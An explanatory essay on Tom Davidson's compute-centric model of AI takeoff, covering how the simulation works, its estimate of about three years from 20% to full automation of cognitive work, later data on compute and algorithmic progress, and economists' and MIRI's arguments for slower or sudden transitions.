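# Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff: gradual automation and a fast transition

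## The question Davidson asks and how his model is built

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a noticeable share of human mental work to being able to do all of it. A short takeoff would leave governments and researchers little time to act on early warnings and make it more likely that one developer gets far ahead of the rest. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), modeled this period in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate 100%. The median across his 10,000 simulations was about three years.

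In Davidson's model, AI improves gradually but can still get through the transition quickly. Before 2023, the dispute had mostly been between people who expected gradual improvement and therefore a slow takeoff, and people who expected a sudden jump and therefore a fast one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made the best-known case for a gradual, slow takeoff in 2018, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to expect a transition of days or months.

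### What counts as automating 20% of the work

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's job includes many of these tasks, such as inspecting the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from one second to the next. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, which is roughly the total people earned while doing it.

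AI can "readily automate" a task if replacing the people who do it would be profitable, if organisations that made it a priority could finish the engineering and rearrange their workflows within a year, and if the world has enough computing power to run AI in place of all those people. A task can meet these conditions before anyone has automated it. Because of the condition about computing power, automating a task requires more than performing it. If people write a billion emails a day, one excellent email-writing AI on one machine can perform the task, but automating it takes enough copies to write more than a billion emails a day.

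The term 20%-AI means AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and 100%-AI means AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson defines takeoff as the time it takes to go from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is one AI system, or many working together, that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few one-off successes such as automated driving could account for 5%, and by 50% the world might already look very different. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so 20%-AI could add something like $10 trillion a year. In 2023 he estimated that AI was still below 1%, since estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion and 1% of the world's wage bill is about $500 billion.

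All of this concerns capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities grow. Impact takeoff is the speed at which AI's effects on the world grow, and the two speeds can differ. Regulators might keep capable AI out of the economy for decades, or firms might adopt advanced AI much faster than they adopted less capable AI. In the long version of his study, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two and the harder to forecast, and he trusts his model mainly for capabilities takeoff.

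### From Bio Anchors to the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson started from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computing it would have taken to train a transformative AI (one that speeds up economic growth about tenfold) if algorithms had stayed as they were in 2020 and people had made a concerted effort lasting several years. She based the estimate on analogies with biological systems and on trends in machine learning. Her median was 10³⁵ FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* multiplies this by ten because AGI is a harder target, which gives 10³⁶. The largest training run he knew of in mid-2022, for Google's language model PaLM, took about 3 × 10²⁴.

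What he keeps from Cotra is the premise that some fixed amount of training compute suffices for AGI. Better algorithms then work like a discount on that amount. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth of the computing that those of 2020 needed for the same result, each FLOP in 2025 is worth ten FLOP of 2020. Physical computing multiplied by this efficiency is effective compute, and for the largest training run of the day it comes to:

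effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms, and FLOP per dollar measures the quality of the hardware. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add.

Davidson measures the size of the takeoff period by the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He considers the evidence for this weak, and found anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

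Cotra had projected software, hardware and spending along preset trends, each growing at first by about 28% a year. Together that makes 84%, or 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eleven years to cross. Davidson made two additions. First, investment and research respond to progress, so spending and the number of researchers rise rapidly once AI looks valuable enough. Second, AI that falls well short of AGI already does part of the research on chips and algorithms, which brings the next improvement sooner.

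The Full Takeoff Model combines all this in a simulation. Davidson designed it, and the research group Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the accompanying website, where visitors can enter their own values and see how the results change.

### How the model makes automation gradual

The simulation uses a curve that gives the share of tasks AI can automate after a training run of a given size. Davidson sets the training requirement for AGI, which can do 100% of tasks, and the gap, which is the ratio between that requirement and the one for 20% of tasks. His best guesses are 10³⁶ effective FLOP for 100% and 10³² for 20%, a gap of 10,000. The code calculates the rest of the curve from these inputs. It takes the seventh root of the gap as its unit, about 3.73 in this case, and divides the AGI requirement by some power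 of that unit to get each lower threshold.

| Share of cognitive tasks | Divide 10³⁶ by | Effective FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10³⁶ |
| 50% | unit⁴ ≈ 193 | 5 × 10³³ |
| 20% | unit⁷ = 10,000 | 10³² |
| 10% | unit^8.5 ≈ 72,000 | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5% | unit^9.5 ≈ 268,000 | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 0% | unit^10.5 = 1,000,000 | 10³⁰ |

The code interpolates linearly between the rows on a logarithmic scale. Starting from 10³⁰, successive tenfold increases add about 9%, 11%, 17.5%, 19%, 22% and 22% of all tasks to what AI can do. No tenfold increase adds more than about 22%.

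*Takeoff speeds report* gives Davidson's reasons for the shape. Recent orders of magnitude had unlocked very few tasks, so he expected a gradual transition in which each unlocks more than the one before. He also chose the shape partly for convenience. He suspected that the stretch from about 1% to 20% is at least as long as the stretch from 20% to 100%, but the rule makes it only about half as long. With AGI at 10³⁰ and four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100%, his own guess would have put the 1% threshold near 10²². Training runs had already passed that, and AI was plainly not earning what 1% of the world's cognitive work would bring in.

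Davidson gives tasks in software and hardware research slightly lower thresholds than tasks in the economy at large, so by the time AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive work, it may be doing 40% of the work of improving AI.

### One step of the simulation

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the mathematics in compact form. The model is built around three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research, and each takes in capital, labour, effective compute and a level of automation. The approach draws substantially on earlier economic models of automation, including one by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

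1. The simulation multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. The threshold curve shows which tasks AI can now perform. The simulation checks that there is also enough computing power to run AI in place of the people who do them. There nearly always is, unless AGI turns out to need very little training.
3. Research goes on with a new division of labour: AI does the tasks within its reach, and people and equipment do the others. The effects of investment and automation multiply. If investment doubles the inputs to hardware research and automation doubles them again, the total rises fourfold.
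4. This research yields better software and better chips. New software can run at once on every chip in the world, whereas a new chip design has to wait for factories to produce it.
5. AI also does some of the work in the ordinary economy, so world output grows faster and spending on chips grows with it. If growth in output goes from 3% to 7% a year, growth in spending on the largest training run gains the same four percentage points.
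6. Better software, cheaper computing and a bigger budget make for a larger training run, and the next step starts with more tasks within AI's reach.

In this loop, additional effective compute makes it possible both to train AI that can do more tasks and to run more copies of AI on tasks already automated.

### What research costs, and when investors wake up

Davidson takes the link between research and progress in step 4 from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which progress depends on research effort and each improvement takes more effort than the last. He expresses this with a number, r, which is how many times the technology doubles when the total research ever done in the field doubles.

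For hardware, he found r by dividing two growth rates. The FLOP per dollar of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI, grew by 28% a year between 2006 and 2022, and cumulative spending on semiconductor research had recently grown by about 5.4% a year, so r = 5.2. Software was harder to estimate, and the data are poor. OpenAI had found that the computing needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, halved about every 16 months, while research effort in computer vision grew by perhaps 20% a year. This suggests an r of about 2.5. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson halves this to 1.25, following Cotra, who thought researchers would make slower progress on something nobody had done before than on a benchmark that gives quick feedback. The formula implies that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times the effort of the previous one, which is 14% more for hardware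 and 74% more for software.

Once AI does all the software research, the value of r for software determines whether progress accelerates. Suppose a thousand AIs need a year to double the total research ever done. In that time software improves by a factor of 2^r, so the same chips can run 2^r times as many AIs. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work. If r is above 1, the workforce has more than doubled, so it finishes in less than a year, and the next round is faster still, even with no new chips. This is a software intelligence explosion, which Davidson calls a "software-only singularity". If r is below 1, each round takes longer than the last and progress gradually fades. His central value is 1.25, but his simulations use values from 0.8 to 5, and he expected r to fall as software improved.

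Davidson uses a simpler rule for human effort. He assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential when it could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which would be worth about $3 trillion a year. By the table above, this requires a training run of roughly 5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP. Annual growth in the labour and capital used for hardware research then rises from 4% to 17%, and annual growth in the labour used for software research rises from 20% to 25%. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. After that, spending on the run doubles about every three years, and any extra economic growth adds to that rate.

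He calls these assumptions "hacky" because he sets the growth rates by hand instead of deriving them from what investors stand to gain. Hardware progress also responds slowly to increased spending because it depends on cumulative research. If annual spending growth jumped overnight from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

### How far the remaining human tasks hold things back

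When AI can do half of all tasks, people still have to do the other half, and those remaining tasks may limit the whole economy's output. The Full Takeoff Model represents this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Its substitution parameter, ρ, sets how far abundance in one task can make up for scarcity in another.

The simplest case has no machinery, only people spread evenly over all tasks. AI then automates a share x. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining 1 − x, where each task now has 1/(1−x) times as many workers as before. If AI does no more than keep pace on its own tasks, total output rises by that same factor. This is the minimum. The maximum comes when AI produces without limit on its tasks, so that only human work is scarce. Davidson gives both bounds:

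1/(1−x) ≤ growth factor of output ≤ 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

His best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 1 + 2 = 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. Where output falls in each range depends on how many copies of AI are running.

A more negative ρ means a stronger bottleneck. At ρ = −1, the exponent drops to 2, and automating half of all tasks can at most quadruple output. As ρ becomes more negative, the exponent approaches 1 and the maximum falls towards the minimum, so even unlimited AI contributes little beyond freeing people for other work. As ρ rises towards zero, the maximum grows without limit. Davidson had only loosely relevant evidence for choosing ρ. The choice matters because the model applies the same formula to research, where ρ affects how much AI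 speeds up its own development while some research tasks still need people.

The full model also limits AI's effect by assigning a fixed share of tasks to machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the limit is the computing power available for experiments.

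### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes some of the most contested claims about AI. One is that enough computing power would have produced AGI even with the algorithms of 2020, so later ideas only reduce the amount needed. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that AGI requires a new kind of algorithm. It also assumes a fixed list of tasks, although real economies keep creating new ones. *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that this objection has some force and suggests working around it by choosing a more negative ρ and counting the new tasks in the training requirement for AGI.

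The model also has no deployment lags. AI takes over a task as soon as it readily can, and the people it displaces immediately start other work. Davidson thought this omission mattered less for AI research and chip production than for trades that deal with the public, where regulation and distrust are stronger. *GATE* (2025), a later model with many of the same parts, includes adjustment costs for computing and other capital, so production capacity cannot expand without friction. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of *GATE*, Greenblatt names Davidson's model among the earlier ones that left out such considerations.

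The model does not treat data as a separate input, although training requires examples and practice environments. The inputs to computing were doubling every one to three years, but the supply of high-quality data was not. Takeoff could be slower than in the simulation if data are hard to obtain, or faster if they are easy to produce.

The most important premise for the old dispute is that AI improves continuously. Davidson defines a substantial discontinuity as a sudden jump of more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace. The simulation has no mechanism for such a jump and can only approximate one with a very small gap. He accounted for jumps separately, by adjusting the results when he stated his own probabilities. Because the threshold curve assumes smooth improvement, running the model provides no evidence that AI will improve smoothly. The simulation calculates how many years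 the improvement takes.

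## Davidson's case for a gradual transition that takes about three years

Davidson estimates the length of the transition by dividing the effective FLOP gap, which is the distance from 20%-AI to AGI, by the speed at which the largest training run grows. He is unsure of both numbers, but they would have to be badly wrong for the transition to last decades. Once AI can add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, he expects new investment and AI's own research to make training runs grow so quickly that AGI arrives within about ten years, unless AGI requires an extremely large training run.

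### How far AI has to go

On Davidson's figures, the gap between 20%-AI and AGI can be at most 11.5 orders of magnitude, because the largest training run of the time fell that far short of his estimate for AGI. (His summary puts the shortfall at 7.5, which does not fit his estimate.) He also doubted that a training run 300 times larger would produce 20%-AI, which lowers the maximum gap to nine orders of magnitude.

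Evidence from language models suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more, and anyone could try both models and compare them. Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to get from 20% of tasks to all of them. Language benchmarks also supported a wide gap, since on the trends of the time, models would need about four orders of magnitude more compute to master some tests than others. Paid work varies more than tests do, so its gap could be wider.

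Davidson used human brain size to estimate a gap of about two orders of magnitude in training compute between 20%-AI and AGI. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. A brain ten times larger is about 24 such steps away, or 120 points, which seemed enough to get from 20%-AI to AGI. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute. If training compute only has to grow in proportion to brain size, the gap shrinks to one order of magnitude. Davidson admits that this is a heroic extrapolation. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Such an AI could automate 20% of work long before it could do the rest.

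The way firms organise jobs could narrow the gap. Davidson cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found in 2018 that most occupations include some tasks machine learning could do, but that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. By the time AI is good enough for firms to make such changes within a year, it may be nearly good enough to do the whole job.

Long tasks could widen the gap. AI may learn some work from examples that each take seconds of thought, while other work requires practice on problems that take months. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude if the hardest tasks require practice on month-long problems.

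Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude, a compromise between analogies with language models and with brains. He found it hard to reconcile fewer than two with the way language models improve with size, or many more than five with the difference that brain size makes in people and chimpanzees. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither measures the share of paid work that AI of a given size can do.

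### How fast AI gets there

If human investment alone drives progress, the crossing takes about eight years. For this simple calculation, Davidson assumes that companies demonstrate each new AI but never put it to work. After wake-up, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers take over a growing share of the world's chips. Once that share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 0.4. Growth averages about 0.5 over the whole period, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes about eight years.

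The Full Takeoff Model lengthens this to about twelve years, still with no help from AI. It includes frictions that the simple version leaves out, such as the wait for factories to produce new chips and the efficiency lost when many researchers work at the same time.

Automation then raises the average speed about two and a half times, which cuts the twelve years to about five. This is the largest change in the sequence, and it requires no sudden jump in what AI can do.

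The model produces a five-year transition when every input has its best-guess value. The median of three years comes from 10,000 simulations, in which each input could take any value between a cautious and an aggressive one. Some combinations contradicted the facts, because if AGI needed little training and the gap was wide, AI would already have been doing a good share of the world's work. The simulation therefore redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This excluded many of the wide gaps, which lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median transition to about four years.

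The estimate falls by a final year because the simulations allow for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work. In the runs where it is, AI already does most of the work of improving AI by the time it can do 20% of the work in the economy. Someone who accepts all of Davidson's best guesses but doubts this possibility should expect the transition to take closer to five years than three.

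### What the simulations give

The table shows how many years pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "AI research" covers both software and hardware.

| Estimate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, AI research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Simulations with AGI at about 10³¹ FLOP, whole economy | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
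| Simulations with AGI at about 10³¹ FLOP, AI research | 1.7 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Davidson's own probabilities, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own probabilities, AI research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The simulated figures exclude runs that don't reach full automation by 2100. With the main set of inputs, these are at least a tenth of all runs, and excluding them probably removes some of the slowest transitions.

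The estimated times for AI research are longer because they are measured from an earlier point. When AI can do 20% of AI research, it may be able to do much less than 20% of other work, and people still do most of the research that leads to the next improvement.

Davidson adjusted the simulation results to reach his own probabilities. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a transition shorter than a year, mostly because he thought a sudden jump was possible. He also lengthened transitions in general by about 30%, because it takes time to put AI to work in research, move people to other tasks and gather training data. He did not account for a deliberate slowdown out of caution.

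In these simulations, even a gradual transition ends very fast. Ten years before full automation, the efficiency of AI software doubles every 2.9 years in the median case. It doubles every 2.4 years with five years to go, every 1.2 years with two to go, and about every ten weeks with one to go. The doubling time of world output at the same points falls from 21 years to 8.4, 2.4 and 0.7 years. Davidson thinks output grows too fast in the model because it has no deployment lags.

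He also moved one input at a time from its cautious to its aggressive value. The training requirement for AGI mattered most, followed by the effective FLOP gap. A low requirement shortens the transition in two ways. It rules out a wide gap, and it means that AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. Developers can then cross much of the gap by using more chips. Most simulated transitions of under a year happen this way.

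The next most important factors were the losses when many researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, the relative ease of automating AI research, and the bottleneck from tasks that still need people. The seventh factor was how far extra thinking time can replace training. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought such methods could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller and bring AGI forward by about five years.

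A wider gap also makes AGI arrive earlier if the requirement for AGI stays fixed, because useful AI appears sooner and has longer to help with research. With an AGI requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, the model gives 2044 for AGI, six years earlier than Cotra's method with the same requirement. With a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP and a gap of six orders of magnitude, it gives 2050, twelve years earlier than Cotra's method.

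### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at about 100% of cognitive tasks. He expects it within a year of AGI unless people deliberately slow down, mainly because developers could run so many AIs as researchers.

In Davidson's rough example, 20,000 good researchers work on AI software and double its efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the easier discoveries are gone, so he multiplies this by 100, to 4 million researcher-years per doubling.

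Davidson estimates the workforce by assuming that a four-month training run of 10³² FLOP produces AGI. The chips used for that run perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. If the developer sets aside a tenth of them for AI researchers, and each researcher needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the chips can run about 100 million researchers. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives 0.04 years, or about two weeks, for the first doubling. Davidson uses a somewhat more cautious estimate of about a month.

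The example assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without much loss, and the loss from parallel work was the third most important input in Davidson's analysis. The later doublings could also be slower if software has become even harder to improve, if experiments need more computing than anyone has, or if new methods only help after another training run of several months. If AGI needs less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, developers may not have enough chips to run a large AI workforce. Davidson still expected superintelligence within a year, partly because AI would already have been speeding up chip design and production for some time. He thought software progress would more likely than not accelerate by itself, though later estimates of this differ.

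### The inputs of 2023 against later data

Algorithms have improved much faster than Davidson assumed. He expected their efficiency to double every two and a half years, which is growth of about 1.3-fold a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that John Crox checked the model against Epoch AI data in 2025 and found that efficiency had tripled every year. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold.

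The error comes from the ImageNet data. Researchers had already made the easy gains on that task, while leading AI systems still had plenty of room to improve. Davidson knew that most measurements gave a doubling time of one to two years, and he warned that a faster rate than the one he used would make AGI arrive two to five years earlier and shorten the transition.

How much faster remains uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates, all between about three and four times a year. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, when it includes the later stages of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gets a much higher figure by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score.

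Chip performance per dollar and training compute have also grown faster than Davidson assumed in 2023. AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, whereas Davidson worked from a past trend of 28%. According to the same page, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 170 times as much as PaLM.

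Investors also began spending heavily on AI before the wake-up, which Davidson's main scenario placed around 2034. When he wrote, investment in AI was in the tens of billions of dollars a year. Capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. In the first years after wake-up, Davidson's growth rates raise the cost of the largest training run by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Epoch AI finds that training costs have already been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year.

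Giving models more time to think has also helped, as Davidson expected. The first models that reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

### Whether newer data shorten the transition

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Davidson's model puts AGI at around 2030 with Epoch's numbers, compared with a median of 2043 in the original simulations. Faster growth explains only part of the shift. Crox also lowered the training requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, while the original curve implied that models of their size could do none.

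Epoch's own later model, *GATE*, gives 2034 with its median settings. It replaces the wake-up with an imaginary planner that invests in AI whenever doing so increases total consumption over time. The planner divides the economy's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital, and in the standard version it foresees everything. Users can make the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation will require, or have it undervalue research that benefits others. Both changes tend to reduce investment. Users can also choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over find other work or leave the labour force for good.

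*GATE* is a useful check on the investment rates that Davidson set by hand, but the date it predicts does not independently support his. Both models tie automation to training compute, assume a fixed list of tasks and leave out data.

The newer inputs bring the transition forward far more than they shorten it. In Crox's rerun, the stretch from 20% to full automation begins in 2026 instead of 2036. Going from wake-up to full automation takes two to three years, down from four under the original settings. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows by slightly more than one order of magnitude. By simple division, it would therefore cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in just under four years even if AI did none of the research, compared with eight years in Davidson's simple calculation.

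That pace may not last through the transition, however. Many of Davidson's fastest transitions depend on developers taking over chips that are idle or used for other work after AI reaches 20%, and early investment leaves fewer of those chips to take over. The leading laboratories still use a minority of the world's AI computing, but Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend on chip production, and the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of training compute. Longer training runs have also increased training compute, but Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

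Slower growth in computing could also slow the gains from software, which Davidson treats as a separate factor. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If many improvements work like this, part of the measured progress in algorithms came from training larger models, and that part would fade if models stopped growing. The essay also attributes much of the progress to better training data, which Davidson's model does not treat as a separate input.

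These revisions all concern speed and the total requirement for AGI. Crox kept the gap between 20% and 100% automation at four orders of magnitude in his main scenario, so the length of the transition in his rerun still depends on Davidson's comparisons with GPT-2, GPT-3 and the human brain.

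## The cases for a slower transition, a sudden one, and no forecast at all

For the transition to take three years, AI has to speed up its own development while people still do part of the work. Some economists doubt that it can, because the work left to people may limit the overall pace.

### The tasks that still need people

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that machines cannot yet do "weak links". Every task in their model of the economy is essential, so total output stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) in Davidson's notation, determines how tight this limit is. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. At zero, more of one task cannot make up for less of another, and at one or above no single task can hold the economy back.

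Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.67. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61 for the tasks within AI research. Davidson's bottleneck formula then gives these upper limits on the growth of output:

| Elasticity | ρ | Half of tasks automated | 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.61 | −0.64 | 5.9 times | about 370 times |
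| 0.67 | −0.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |

The middle and bottom rows are close when AI does half of the tasks. The top row describes a different case, in which AI that does 90% of research speeds it up less than thirtyfold at best.

In a starker example from Jones and Tonetti, AI does unlimited amounts of all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy, and output rises by about 18%. This assumes that output from every other task stays the same, so it leaves out the gain from people moving to those tasks, which Davidson's formula includes. With Davidson's elasticity, the same calculation would more than double output.

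Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have vanished. Most growth came from automating new tasks, and improving machines on old ones yields little. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They also assume an elasticity of 0.3, although the loss is still 57% at an elasticity of 0.1.

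They then run the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Both scenarios take the speed of automation from history. Davidson derives it from the growth of training runs, and he expects that growth to let AI automate most cognitive tasks within a few years. A low elasticity would slow his transition, but elasticity ranked only sixth in importance when he varied the inputs one at a time. Jones and Tonetti also forecast output, which is closer to what Davidson calls impact takeoff. Output can grow slowly while AI's abilities grow quickly. As Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*,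 an AI superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system even while weak links hold back its benefits.

### Scarce computing for experiments

AI research has its own bottleneck because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million AIs doing research might achieve little if they had to share the computing power that a thousand human researchers use now.

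Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies respond by using far more computing per employee, the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so on this measure scarce computing would not stop an intelligence explosion.

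The answer reverses if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models keep growing, so each experiment takes more computing, and its cost rises even as chips get cheaper. With the number of such experiments as the input, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

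Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from above one to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently.

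Losses from parallel work slow progress, as scarce computing does. Under Davidson's best guesses, doubling the research effort at a given moment raises the pace of progress by about 62%. If it raised the pace by only 7%, a very pessimistic value, his model would reach full automation about five years later. This would delay AGI but would not necessarily lengthen the transition.

### Acceleration without new chips

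Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of people. For that to happen, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks and also get more work out of each chip on the tasks it already does. If only the work per chip improves, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck, and if only the share of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the AI workforce never grows.

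Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for capability. The efficiency return is Davidson's r for software, applied to the work AI does per chip. Human tasks place a ceiling on research output, and the capability return is the number of times that ceiling doubles when total research effort doubles. Both returns have to exceed 1, or progress eventually slows down.

The work AI does per unit of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at the leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The efficiency return is the ratio of these growth rates in logarithms, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

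Tadepalli bases the capability return on the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli uses the time people took on METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. With an elasticity of 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

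The 60% figure depends on the 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to every task over one hour would lower it to about 30%. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much real research lacks.

To allow for such errors, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges cover only what researchers have published. Efficiency had the weaker return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Tadepalli's estimates of efficiency progress range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

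The elasticity accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty. If the elasticity were zero and the other inputs kept their central values, the capability return would still be about 1.35. The weak-links argument is therefore strongest when the share of automated tasks doesn't change. If that share rises as quickly as it appears to in METR's data, the bottleneck keeps shrinking, whatever the value of ρ. But Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments, so it cannot be used to answer the objection that Whitfill and Wu tested.

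Davidson has kept working on this question, starting from the point at which AI does all the research. In Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, Davidson's 2025 work with Daniel Eth puts the return to software research between 1 and 4. His work with Thomas Houlden that year gives a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so a value below 1 remains plausible.

All these estimates concern acceleration with fixed hardware. Davidson's three-year transition does not require such acceleration, because companies in his 2023 model keep buying chips throughout.

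In 2026 Davidson and three co-authors analysed the feedback loop that runs through the wider economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on that analysis. In this loop, AI raises output, the extra output pays for chips and data, and these produce better AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress can accelerate even where better algorithms alone would not sustain the acceleration.

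Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strongly AI progress currently feeds back into AI research. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but has been rising.

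### A sudden break in the curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI reject the smooth curve. They expect that a new insight, or a threshold whose position nobody knows beforehand, could take AI from moderately useful to far beyond human ability. Their main precedent is human evolution, where a small change in design made an enormous difference in ability. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans build spacecraft.

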